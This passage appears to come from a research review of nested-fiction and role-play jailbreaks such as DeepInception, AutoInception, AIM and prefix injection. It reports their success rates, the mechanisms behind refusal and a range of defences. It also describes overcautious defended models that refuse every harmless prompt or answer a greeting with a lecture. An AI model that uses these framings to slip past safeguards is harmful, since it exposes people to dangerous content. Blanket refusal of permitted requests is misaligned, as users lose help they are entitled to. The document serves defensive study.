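The earlier version also tested two simple defences, scored on its 0-to-5 scale. One was a *self-reminder*, an instruction in the system prompt that tells the model to watch for harmful output. It cut DeepInception's score from 36.4% to 0.1% on Llama-2, from 23.2% to 0.8% on GPT-3.5 and from 11.2% to 0.8% on GPT-4. The score fell much less on Falcon, from 37.6% to 27.2%, and on Vicuna, from 48.8% to 41.2%. A sentence or two from the operator therefore removed nearly all of the nested story's effect on the three models with more safety training.

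The second defence, *in-context defence*, puts an example of a harmful request and a refusal at the start of the conversation. With this defence, DeepInception scored 0% on Falcon and Llama-2, 0.8% on GPT-4, 2.8% on GPT-3.5 and 31.6% on Vicuna. However, Li and colleagues found that it had a serious side effect on Llama-2. The model refused to write a nested story with a harmless goal, then refused a plain request for some science fiction, and even answered a greeting with a lecture about illegal acts. A score of 0% from a model in this state is weak evidence that it recognised the attack.

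Vicuna was vulnerable to most readable attacks. AutoDAN, which had white-box access, scored 66.4% on it, compared with 48.8% for DeepInception. With the self-reminder defense in place, AutoDAN still scored 61.6%. DeepInception did better than AutoDAN on Falcon and Llama-2, and better than GCG on both models where the team could run GCG.

Another common defence is a *perplexity* filter. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and a filter can reject any prompt that exceeds some limit. This catches many of GCG's strings because they are gibberish. DeepInception consists of ordinary sentences, so Li and colleagues argue that it is harder to filter out. The same is true of DAN and most other templates written by people, so this advantage over GCG is not specific to nesting.

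Li and colleagues also ran the replies from the full AdvBench run through two automatic detectors of harmful text. OpenAI's detector rated 94.0% of GPT-3.5's replies and 100% of GPT-4's as safe. Llama Guard, an open model trained to classify conversations, rated 88.5% and 96.9% as safe. The team presents this as evidence that DeepInception gets past detectors, but the detectors may have been mostly right. GPT-4's average grade on these requests was about 2.3, close to the grade for general or theoretical information, which a detector should let through. Someone would have to read the replies rated safe to tell which explanation is correct.

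One published transcript shows that a model can go along with the nested fiction and still produce nothing dangerous. The team gave GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, a picture of a munition inside several picture frames and asked for a nested story about building something similar. GPT-4V wrote all the layers, but its characters planned a harmless decoy with a tracking device and discussed which environmentally friendly paint to use.

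### Which parts of the template matter

To see whether nesting helps, Li and colleagues compared the full template with reduced versions that kept only the scene, only the layers, or the scene and layers with a single character in each layer. They collected three replies to each request in a sample of AdvBench. The direct request and the version with only a scene scored lowest, so putting the request in a plain story was not enough in this experiment. Adding layers raised the score, and the full template scored highest.

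The reduced versions and the full template differ in more than structure, though. The versions with layers include an instruction for the characters to propose steps towards the goal, which the scene-only version lacks, so layers may have helped partly by making the model more specific. The full template adds several characters per layer and closing instructions to give practical detail, and its advantage could just as easily come from the instructions as from the characters. Chowdhury and colleagues found that task and format instructions had a large effect in their own role-play templates, so this explanation is plausible. Every reduced version includes the pretext, so the comparison cannot show how much it contributes.

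In tests that varied one setting at a time, adding characters improved the score up to a point. Going from one layer to five also improved it, but with too many layers the model's output sometimes drifted from the original request. The best scene differed between Falcon and Vicuna, but science fiction worked fairly well on both. Li and colleagues guess that this depends on each model's training data. Results also varied by subject, from about 20% to 60% on the earlier scale, with fraud, phishing, firearms and cheating among the most successful.

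### Follow-up questions

If the story put the model into a lasting state of obedience, the model should keep answering harmful requests after the story ends. Li and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In one, they followed the story with new direct requests that were unrelated to it and used no template. In the other, they asked general follow-up questions about the goal the characters had been pursuing. The table shows the results on the earlier scale, where a refusal scores 0%. The two experiments used different sets of requests, so each needs its own starting score.

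| Model | Story | After five new direct requests | Story (second set) | After three questions about the story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-7B | 37.6% | 50.0% | 16.0% | 37.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 48.8% | 12.3% | 28.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.2% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 11.2% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 42.7% |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 refused every new direct request, so they had not become generally obedient. Yet when the questions were about the story they had just written, their scores roughly tripled. A single question raised GPT-4's score from 16.0% to 36.0%. The effect seems to have carried over through the conversation itself, where the goal already had a fictional setting and the model had already begun to help.

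Falcon's apparent exception may have little to do with DeepInception. When the team graded the same kind of experiment on the later scale, Falcon's score after a PAIR attack rose from 26.0% to 65.1% over five direct requests, nearly as high as the 73.4% it reached after DeepInception. Falcon may have answered many direct requests regardless of what came before them. Sending the same requests in a fresh conversation would have settled this, which the comparison with PAIR cannot do.

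On the later scale, the new direct requests scored 28.3% on GPT-4 and 31.1% on GPT-3.5 after DeepInception, compared with 20% for a full refusal. The corresponding scores for PAIR are listed as 0.0% on both models, but an average of grades from 1 to 5 cannot be zero. The table on the earlier scale, which allowed zero, also lists 0.0% for PAIR, so these values were most likely carried over from it. They could also stand for missing data. Either way, they don't show that the models refused more firmly after PAIR than after DeepInception.

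The later version of the paper adds *AutoInception*, which automates the questions about the story. The attacker first sends the target the DeepInception template. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then writes general questions related to the harmful goal and refines them over three rounds. Li and colleagues did not trust a judge's scores to guide these revisions, so they always told GPT-4o-mini that its last attempt had received the lowest grade, which pushed it to ask for something more harmful.

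AutoInception raised scores considerably on Jailbench, a second collection of harmful requests. The plain template scored between 21.6% and 22.8%, depending on the model. These scores correspond to average grades of 1.08 to 1.14, so at most 2% to 3.5% of the replies can have been complete successes. With the automated questions, scores ranged from 30.9% to 69.9%, or average grades of about 1.5 to 3.5. On these requests, the nested story achieved almost nothing by itself, and most of the harm came from the follow-up conversation, which a test that grades only the first reply to the template would miss. But the added rounds also give the attacker more attempts, and an attacker who asked four questions without any story would have had the same advantage.

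### The 2025 "Inception" note

In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publicises security flaws and coordinates their repair, described a similar technique in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. David Kuzsmar, who reported it, called it "Inception". The attacker asks the model to imagine a scenario, sets up a second scenario inside the first, and keeps prompting within the inner one until the model stops applying its safety rules.

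The CERT Coordination Center listed eight affected services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. Almost the same wording worked on all of them, which the centre took as a sign of a systemic weakness. It rated the jailbreak as being of low severity on its own, while warning that a motivated attacker could use it to obtain instructions about weapons or drugs, phishing emails or malicious code. (The other jailbreak in the note has nothing to do with fiction. The attacker asks the model how it should *not* reply to a request, then alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions.)

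The note is good evidence that some form of nested fiction still worked on major commercial services about a year and a half after Li and colleagues published DeepInception. The centre gave no success rates or model versions, so the note does not establish how well it worked. The centre also did not mention DeepInception. The two attacks share an idea and part of a name, but Kuzsmar's takes several messages, which makes it closer to AutoInception than to the original template.

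It is also unclear how the companies responded. According to the centre, various vendors sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. But the vendor entries in the same note include a statement only from DeepSeek, and show none received from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI or X. The note lists DeepSeek among the affected services but marks its vendor entry "Not Affected". DeepSeek's statement helps to explain this contradiction. The company accepted that the example was a traditional jailbreak but denied that it revealed an architectural flaw, saying that the model had hallucinated the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" it disclosed.

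### One model writing every character

In the original DeepInception template, one model writes every character's lines in a single reply, although the characters, discussions and layers can make the template sound like an attack on a group of agents. The characters don't have their own system prompts or receive messages from one another, and one can't refuse while the rest continue. If the model declines the request, it writes none of their lines.

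In a GPT-4o transcript from the paper by Li and colleagues, the user asked for characters on several layers to discuss where the building in a photograph stood. The characters proposed coordinates that differed only in the last decimal places, and those in the final discussion agreed on an answer. Several characters had the same names, and in the deeper layers GPT-4o stopped writing out the conversations and left a note to repeat the pattern. The agreement among dozens of characters was GPT-4o repeating its own guess.

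AutoInception uses two models, but the second belongs to the attacker and the target is a single chat model, so all of Li and colleagues' scores are single-model results. In a multi-agent debate, any agent that receives the template can write the entire nested story by itself, with all its characters, before another agent has sent a message.

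## Why these templates succeed

Some explanations of why jailbreak templates work are based on how developers train chat models, and others on measurements of what happens inside a model as it reads a template. Most of these explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions about what else should weaken a refusal. None is settled, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the best-known one a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for these failures are insufficiently understood.

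### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The best-known explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed that safety training fails in two ways.

One reason these templates succeed is called *competing objectives*. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In *prefix injection*, for example, the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic agreement. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless. A refusal is then unlikely, because in the model's training text people rarely agree eagerly and then decline. *Refusal suppression* is more direct. The attacker tells the model not to use apologies, disclaimers or the usual vocabulary of refusal.

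Wei and colleagues tested both attacks on 32 harmful prompts, with controls that changed only the part they thought mattered. GPT-4 answered 7 of the 32 when told to open with the agreement, 2 when told to open with a plain "Hello!", and 1 with no attack at all. It answered 8 under the ban on refusals and none when the researchers inverted the rules to invite apologies. The numbers are small, but both attacks succeeded more often than their controls, as predicted.

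*Mismatched generalisation* means that a model has skills its safety training doesn't cover. The team's main example is Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to follow requests written in Base64, but its safety training probably contained few of them, and it answered 11 of the 32 requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 1, mostly because it could not read the encoding. A more capable model can therefore be more vulnerable to this kind of attack.

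Role-play, by contrast, worked better on the less capable model. AIM, a popular template in which a fictional Machiavelli invents an amoral chatbot, succeeded on 97% of the prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. Any chat model can play a character, so the attack does not depend on an advanced skill.

The table applies the two explanations to the parts of a role-play template. Wei and colleagues attribute the effect of DAN's dense instructions and fixed opening to competing objectives, and the effect of unusual output formats to mismatched generalisation. The other entries are extensions of their reasoning.

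| Part of the template | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Character | Playing the part well means answering | Safety training may include few requests put to characters |
| Claim that the rules do not apply | Gives an instruction that conflicts with refusing | Little bearing |
| Order to stay in character | Makes a refusal a failure to follow instructions | Little bearing |
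| Required opening or format | Makes a refusal an unlikely continuation | Unusual formats may lie outside safety training |
| Story around the request | Turns answering into completing a writing task | Requests inside fiction may lie outside safety training |

If the mismatched generalisation explanation is right, training a model on role-play attacks should stop those attacks but not others. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 this way. AIM failed against Claude on all 32 prompts and on all 317 in a larger set. On the larger set, it succeeded 86% of the time against GPT-4. (The paper's text gives a 0% success rate for every role-play attack on Claude, but its results table shows one, a developer-mode prompt with a rant added, succeeding 9% of the time.) Yet for each of the 32 prompts, at least one of the 28 attacks tested still worked on Claude. Claude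 also refused a harmless question placed inside the role-play templates, much as the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused simple sums. The training seems to have taught Claude to recognise a style of prompt.

Combining attacks should also move a prompt further from anything in safety training. A combination of prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 succeeded against GPT-4 on 56% of the prompts, and adding further elements raised this to 94%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also combines techniques that a model can resist individually.

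The two explanations are flexible enough to fit almost any successful template after the fact. A nested story, for example, fits both. Wei and colleagues also had no access to the training data or internals of GPT-4 and Claude, so they could only confirm their account indirectly.

### Shallow safety training

Prefix injection suggests, more specifically, that safety training is *shallow*, meaning that it mainly changes how a reply begins. A model trained this way learns to open with a refusal when it reads a harmful request, but learns much less about stopping once it has started to answer. A template would then only have to get the model past its first few words.

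Wei and colleagues argue that once a model has begun a reply, it strongly favours continuing over abruptly reversing. This would explain why many templates dictate the opening of the reply. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) makes a related argument about multiple-choice questions, where the required format leaves no room for a refusal. DeepInception also fits this explanation, since the harmful part comes only after layers of story.

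Other experiments suggest that safety training changes a model less than its refusals imply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, retrained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but an internal measure of those requests' harmfulness hardly changed.

But the opening of a reply cannot be all that matters. GPT-4V wrote every layer of a DeepInception story about a munition, but had the characters plan a harmless decoy. If its safety training had affected only the first few words, the characters should have planned a real one.

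### A direction for refusal

Measurements inside a model can test some of these ideas more directly. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token by a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an *activation*. Researchers can treat an activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find a direction in this space that corresponds to some property, they average the activations for inputs with the property and subtract the average for inputs without it:

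r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

Researchers can then measure how far any activation extends along the direction r, or change the activation along r and observe the model's behaviour. Only changing the activation can show that r affects behaviour.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in the activations that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped most refusals of harmful requests. On Qwen 14B, for instance, the success rate of direct requests from HarmBench rose from 9.5% to 84.3%. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

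In some models, the effect of removing the direction depended on the system prompt. On Llama-2 7B, the success rate was 22.6% with the default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and 79.9% without it. On Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the wording of the guidelines is only part of the reason for this difference, and that the two model families respond differently to system-level instructions in general.

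If one direction controls refusal, a successful jailbreak should weaken the signal along it, and Arditi and colleagues found that GCG-style suffixes do. Later work disputes that there is only one such direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found different directions for different kinds. Safety refusals were closer to one another than to refusals based on a lack of ability. But steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The study attributes this to a common core of internal features, alongside others that shape the style of each refusal. A single direction is therefore a useful approximation, but it may miss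 what is particular to role-play.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A weaker refusal signal could mean that the template made the request look harmless to the model, or that the model detected the harm but the template stopped this from leading to a refusal. To distinguish these possibilities, Zhao and colleagues measured activations in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens between the request and the reply.

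At the end of the request, the model's activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model gave the wrong response. Just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. The refusal signal seems to form late. Without the formatting tokens between the request and the reply, Llama-3's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

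To check that the two signals do different things, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a given request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which also resembles a refusal. Pushing the activations along the harm direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This means the harm direction changes the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly makes the model decline.

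Successful jailbreaks differed in which signal they changed. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the model register a harmful request as harmless. Templates and GCG suffixes generally weakened the refusal signal, and in some cases the harm signal stayed high. A detector built on the harm signal caught every successful template jailbreak on the two Llama models but only 53.5% on Qwen2, so close to half of the successful template jailbreaks on Qwen2 also seem to have disguised the harm.

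Chowdhury and colleagues made similar measurements with their four professional role-play templates. They took the difference in activations between harmful requests and matched harmless ones, first without a template (r) and then with one (δ), and calculated how much of the original difference remained:

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖².

The numerator measures how far δ extends in the direction of r. A ρ of 1 means the difference along r is as strong as it was without the template, and 0 means none of it remains. When the template had overcome a refusal, ρ in the later layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the reply begins. When the model still refused, ρ where the reply begins was 0.26 to 0.30.

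The two positions are hard to compare fairly because the tokens before the reply come after the rest of the template, while the request does not. Comparing successful and failed attacks at the same position is fairer, though the gap there is smaller. Differences in system messages probably don't explain the pattern, since Gemma had no system message and showed it too.

Chowdhury and colleagues then changed activations just before the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, they ran prompts with the scenario but replaced the outputs of three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) with those from the same prompts without it. Harmful compliance on new requests fell by 56.2 percentage points, while replacing the outputs of random groups of heads had no comparable effect. The reverse swap raised compliance by only 20.5 points, so these heads carry only part of the scenario's influence.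 A broader edit along the scenario direction was much less selective and raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

These results favour competing objectives over the idea that a role-play template works simply by hiding the harm from the model, but they do not rule out mismatched generalisation. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) point out in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that a model may recognise a request as harmful in an unfamiliar setting without refusing it. In that case, the link between recognising harm and refusing fails to generalise.

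### Whether different jailbreaks work the same way

Ball and colleagues asked whether jailbreaks that look unrelated share an internal mechanism. They collected 25 types, including role-play, odd formats and GCG suffixes, and tested them on Qwen1.5 14B, MPT 7B and two versions of Vicuna. For each effective type they calculated a *jailbreak vector*, the average change in the model's activations when the jailbreak is added to a request. They then subtracted one type's vector from the activations while the model answered prompts that had succeeded using other types.

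This stopped nearly all the attacks. After the team subtracted the vector for AIM, the Machiavelli role-play, only 0% to 4.3% of previously successful jailbreaks still worked, depending on the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left 56.5% to 71.4% working. Adding the vectors had the opposite effect. With AIM's vector added, 50% to 87% of harmful requests succeeded without a template, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

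So role-play has something in common with attacks that contain no character, but they may share little more than the result. Each vector is the difference between a prompt the model would refuse and one it would answer, so all of them could contain the loss of the refusal signal, whatever caused it. The experiment shows that different attacks have a common effect, but it provides less evidence about how each one produces it. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) found that non-linear features of the prompt, which a single direction cannot capture, can also predict success and change the outcome.

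Ball and colleagues also found that successful jailbreaks lowered the measured harmfulness of prompts in most of the models, which seems to conflict with the later work. But they took their main measurement at the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues would expect it to reflect refusal rather than harmfulness. When they averaged over the whole prompt instead, the drop was smaller in every model except MPT. The size of the drop also didn't track success. The largest drops came from prompts that hid the request among harmless writing tasks, but on Qwen, a role-play with an evil confidant succeeded 97% of the time with a smaller drop.

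*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) did find an effect specific to role-play, in language models built differently from the usual transformer. Strengthening the refusal signal cut the success rate of prefix injection to 5.0% and of fictional framing to 16.5%, but role-play still succeeded at least 30% of the time. The role-play prompt had added a separate persona signal that pointed away from refusal. Removing this signal alone left role-play's success rate at 79.5%, but removing it and strengthening refusal together lowered the rate to 17.5%. In the transformers tested, the persona signal did not oppose refusal in this way, so the finding may not apply to most chat models. Still, it suggests that asking a model to be a character can work differently from asking it to write about one.

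### Personas and the default assistant

Playing a character may also change what the model is inclined to write, apart from whether it refuses. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Assistant Axis*, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions. They subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average when the model answered as itself. A model's position along the resulting direction, the *Assistant Axis*, measures how close it is to its default character.

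The team tested it with persona prompts from Shah and colleagues' persona modulation dataset. These led to harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Pushing the models towards the assistant end of the axis made harmful replies much rarer, but refusals rose only slightly. The models usually still answered but gave harmless advice, suggesting a boycott, for example, where they had earlier suggested vandalism. Many of the dataset's questions are innocent in themselves, so the axis better explains why a model produces harmful content under a persona than why a template gets past a refusal.

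Lu and colleagues also tried a milder intervention, *activation capping*, which acts only when the model strays too far from its default. At chosen layers, they replaced each activation h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis and τ is a floor. If an activation measures 3 along the axis and the floor is 5, the formula adds 2. An activation already above the floor stays as it is. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The team chose the best settings using these same tests, so the result may be somewhat flattering. Even so, a 60% reduction would leave about a quarter to a third of the attacks working.

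A model can also move away from its assistant persona without any attack. Lu and colleagues call this *persona drift*. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to that persona when helping with code or ordinary writing, but drifted when a user discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. Requests to write in a particular voice had a similar effect, so some fiction may cause drift even when the model is writing the story rather than playing a character.

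Drift away from the assistant persona makes harmful answers possible, but whether the model gives them also depends on the role it plays. When the team gave Qwen a role and then asked a harmful question, distance from the assistant persona correlated moderately with harmful answers (between 0.39 and 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

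### Testing the hypnosis account of DeepInception

Li and colleagues attribute the template's success to hypnosis, in which the nested story moves the model from a "serious" state to a "relaxed" one. Other explanations predict most of their observations without assuming such a state.

Adding layers to the nested story made replies more harmful, up to a point. Competing objectives predicts this because the layered versions also give the model more instructions to carry out. Mismatched generalisation predicts it too, because safety training is unlikely to include many stories five layers deep. Li and colleagues also found that Llama-2 gave harmful text a higher probability after a nested story than after a direct request, but any text about the same goal could have that effect.

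If the hypnosis account is right, a reminder in the system prompt should stop the attack by restoring the model's sense of responsibility. In the later version of the paper, the reminder cut GPT-4's score from 41.6% to 21.6%, barely above the 20% of a full refusal, but GPT-3.5's score rose from 55.6% to 60.4%. The hypnosis account does not explain this difference. Competing objectives would not have predicted these results either, but the idea is consistent with both, because the reminder is one more instruction and different models weigh instructions differently.

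The hypnosis account also doesn't easily explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly refused follow-up requests unless they concerned the story. Lu and colleagues' results help explain this pattern. In their conversations, the content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A new request would therefore largely determine the model's position, whatever story came before it.

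An experiment could separate the explanations by asking the same follow-up question after three different histories: the nested story, a non-fictional discussion of the same goal matched for length and detail, and a nested story about something else. If fiction induces a state, both stories should weaken refusal and the discussion should not. If refusal weakens because the conversation already contains relevant text, the first story and the discussion should have that effect, but the unrelated story should not. Measuring the harm signal, the refusal signal and the Assistant Axis in each condition would show how refusal weakens. Li and colleagues' unrelated requests cover part of this comparison, but they did not test a non-fictional history.

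### What this predicts for groups of models

If these explanations are right, an assigned role, a long shared history and another agent's partial answer can each weaken refusal. A single model's input can also contain all three, so a suitable baseline would be one model given the same role, history and partial answer.

An assigned role should matter most when it is in the system prompt and describes someone who would do harm. In Wei and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, the evil confidant template failed on all 32 prompts as a user message but succeeded on 53% as a system prompt. Ordinary agent roles should have much less effect. Lu and colleagues found that evaluators, reviewers, analysts and consultants were among the roles closest to the assistant, and that activations at that end of the axis very rarely led to harmful answers. A debate in which an attacker has rewritten the roles is therefore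 a much stronger test of what roles can do than a debate between a critic and a reviewer.

A long shared history should weaken refusal if it is already about the harmful goal, as DeepInception's follow-up questions suggest, but length alone should matter less. The models Lu and colleagues tested stayed near their default through long conversations about code, and the latest message best predicted what came next. An experiment that adds rounds of debate therefore needs to separate the effect of the number of rounds from the effect of the harmful text that builds up during them.

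Another agent's partial answer resembles prefix injection because the harmful reply has already begun and the next agent only has to continue it. But in prefix injection the model writes the opening itself, in the same reply. An agent usually receives the other agent's text as part of a new message, followed by the formatting tokens where the refusal signal seems to form. Each turn therefore gives the model a new chance to refuse, so the effect should be weaker than in prefix injection. It could be stronger if the surrounding program presents the earlier text as the agent's own unfinished reply.

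Because the signals for harm and refusal are separate, a model that complies with a template may still register the request as harmful. A multi-agent system might therefore catch the request by asking another agent running on the same model only whether the text is dangerous. This should work less well on a model like Qwen2, where many successful templates also weakened the harm signal.

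## How the templates fare against current models and defences

Most success rates for DAN, DeepInception and similar templates come from models that developers have since replaced. Comparing one of those scores with a new result from a group of agents would mix up the effect of the group with the effect of several years' work on refusals. A useful baseline has to come from the same model that the agents use, with the same defences.

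### Nine attacks on a small open model

In 2026, Mia and colleagues ran a broad test of the older attacks on an agent they built from two small models. Qwen3.5-4B decided whether to call a tool, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024, wrote the final response. The team sent the agent the first 50 harmful requests in AdvBench using each of nine attacks. GPT-5-mini judged the replies, with manual verification.

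| Attack | Method | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN | Evolves readable templates by genetic search | 76% |
| CodeChameleon | Turns the request into an encoded programming task | 62% |
| DeepInception | Places the request in nested stories | 42% |
| TAP | Rewrites the prompt along several branches | 40% |
| Cipher | Writes the request in cipher | 40% |
| PAIR | Rewrites the prompt after each reply | 22% |
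| Jailbroken | Uses techniques from Wei and colleagues | 22% |
| ICA | Shows the model examples of harmful compliance | 2% |
| GCG | Adds a string found by gradient search | 0% |

DeepInception succeeded on 21 of the 50 requests, nearly three years after its publication. With so few requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 56%, so the test cannot rank it against TAP or Cipher. (The resemblance to Llama-2's 42.8% in the original paper is a coincidence, since that percentage came from average grades.)

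The nine attacks had an average success rate of 34%. The 2.51% rate for direct requests to the same model, mentioned earlier, is only a rough baseline because it comes from XSTest. Sending the 50 AdvBench requests without a template would have given a proper baseline.

The experiment also has no control in which Llama answers outside the agent. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough one. When PAIR was used on the same model directly, it succeeded on 20% to 35% of requests, depending on the collection. Its 22% success rate inside the agent falls within that range. The requests and judges were different, but nothing here suggests that putting the model inside an agent made PAIR more effective.

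These results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. Llama-3.1-8B is small and was about two years old when Mia and colleagues published. It is still a reasonable choice for research, because many experimenters run models of this size on their own machines, but its weaknesses differ from those of a large commercial service.

### Defences and their costs

Mia and colleagues repeated the attacks with 16 defences in place. For each defence, they also measured how often the model refused the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, counting partial refusals as refusals. Many of these prompts deliberately resemble dangerous ones, so the refusal rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The table shows seven of the defences, with Llama-3.1-8B as the answering model.

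| Defence | DeepInception | Average of nine attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Response time on XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42% | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.6 s |
| Self-reminder | 8% | 6.4% | 22.0% | 14.7 s |
| Paraphrase | 0% | 0.7% | 33.2% | 41.5 s |
| Aligner | 4% | 4.2% | 16.4% | 93.5 s |
| Self-Eval | 26% | 17.8% | 5.2% | 14.4 s |
| SafeProbing | 2% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 15.5 s |
| Robust Aligned | 8% | 6.7% | 100% | 30.9 s |
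| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0.0% | 100% | 14.2 s |

The self-reminder takes little compute and cut DeepInception's success from 42% to 8%, much as it had cut the template's scores on several older models. It was less effective against AutoDAN and CodeChameleon, which still succeeded on 20% and 18% of requests. The main drawback was that Llama refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts. The increase was much smaller on Qwen3.5-4B, from 2.4% to 4.8%, and the judge rated that model's answers more useful than before.

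In the paraphrase defence, a language model rewrites the user's message before the answering model reads it. This should disrupt attacks that depend on exact characters, such as GCG's strings, but a nested story could in principle survive rewording. It failed here, and the rewriting may have dropped part of the story or softened its instructions. Rewriting seems to have damaged harmless requests too, because the judge's overall score for the usefulness of the answers fell from 76.0% to 47.0%. Plain harmful prompts succeeded slightly more often with the defence (6.5%) than without it (2.5%).

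Other defences check or change the answer after the model has written it. Aligner uses a separately trained model to revise unsafe answers. It stopped most of the jailbreaks but raised the success rate of plain harmful prompts from 2.5% to 23.8%, perhaps because it rewrote some refusals as answers. PARDEN asks the model to repeat its own answer and treats failure to do so as a warning sign. Its results show that a defence that works on one model can fail on another. With Llama, only 2.5% of plain harmful prompts succeeded. With Qwen, the system helped with 44.3% of the harmful prompts and refused half of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

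SafeProbing had the best balance on Llama. It reduced DeepInception's success rate to 2% and left harmless prompts almost unaffected, but on Qwen it roughly doubled the response time. It checks during generation whether the model detects that its own output is unsafe. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model often detects that a request is harmful even when a template has stopped it from refusing.

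Prompt Guard stopped every attack, but it also rejected all 250 harmless prompts. Its accuracy on XSTest was 44.4%, which is what a program would get by refusing all 450 prompts, so these results don't show whether it can recognise a jailbreak. Robust Aligned also rejected every harmless prompt, yet it let through 24% of the CodeChameleon attacks, which encode the harmful request, and 8% of the DeepInception attacks, which place it in a fictional story.

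Mia and colleagues combine security, usefulness and efficiency into an overall score. On Llama, Self-Eval, which has a model judge the text for harm, ranks first and the undefended agent second. This ranking is a poor guide to how well they resist jailbreaks, because the security component uses only the plain prompts in XSTest. Against the nine attacks, Self-Eval let through 17.8% and the undefended agent 34%.

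In a group of agents, a defence can add delay at every call to a model. Paraphrasing added about 28 seconds per response on Llama. At that rate, paraphrasing every call in the seven-call library debate described earlier would add more than three minutes. An operator might therefore protect only the final answer, but Mia and colleagues found cases in which the final answer was safe and the plans or memory behind it were not.

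### Newer open models and a choice of templates

Success rates depend heavily on the target model's age and training. He et al. ran the same attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across three sets of requests, as scored by an automatic classifier. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which accumulates attack strategies as it runs, deliver the request in a single message, while Crescendo and ActorAttack spread it over a conversation.

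| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR (one message) | 23–35% | 20–35% | 3–5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (one message) | 69–74% | 45–51% | 3–5% |
| Crescendo (several messages) | 48–64% | 20–23% | 7–11% |
| ActorAttack (several messages) | 35–42% | 30–42% | 27–41% |

AutoDAN-Turbo was the strongest of the four on the two older models but almost always failed on gpt-oss-20b. A researcher who tested only the single-message attacks would conclude that gpt-oss-20b was nearly immune.

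Shukla and colleagues give another reason not to draw that conclusion from a few failed templates. They tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open models with between 270 million and 120 billion parameters. Trying every jailbreak on every request would take a huge number of queries, so they treated the choice as a *bandit problem*, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. A gambler with many machines must divide plays between finding out which machine pays best and playing it. Their program starts by treating all the jailbreaks equally, then shifts towards the ones that have worked on that model.

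This attack reached average success rates as high as 97% over the 15 models. On gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, it raised success by around 40% compared with the jailbreaks that were strongest across models in general. A model may resist the most famous templates but still be vulnerable to one that few people would try first. The study does not show how far this holds for the largest commercial models, because testing them on the same scale would have cost too much.

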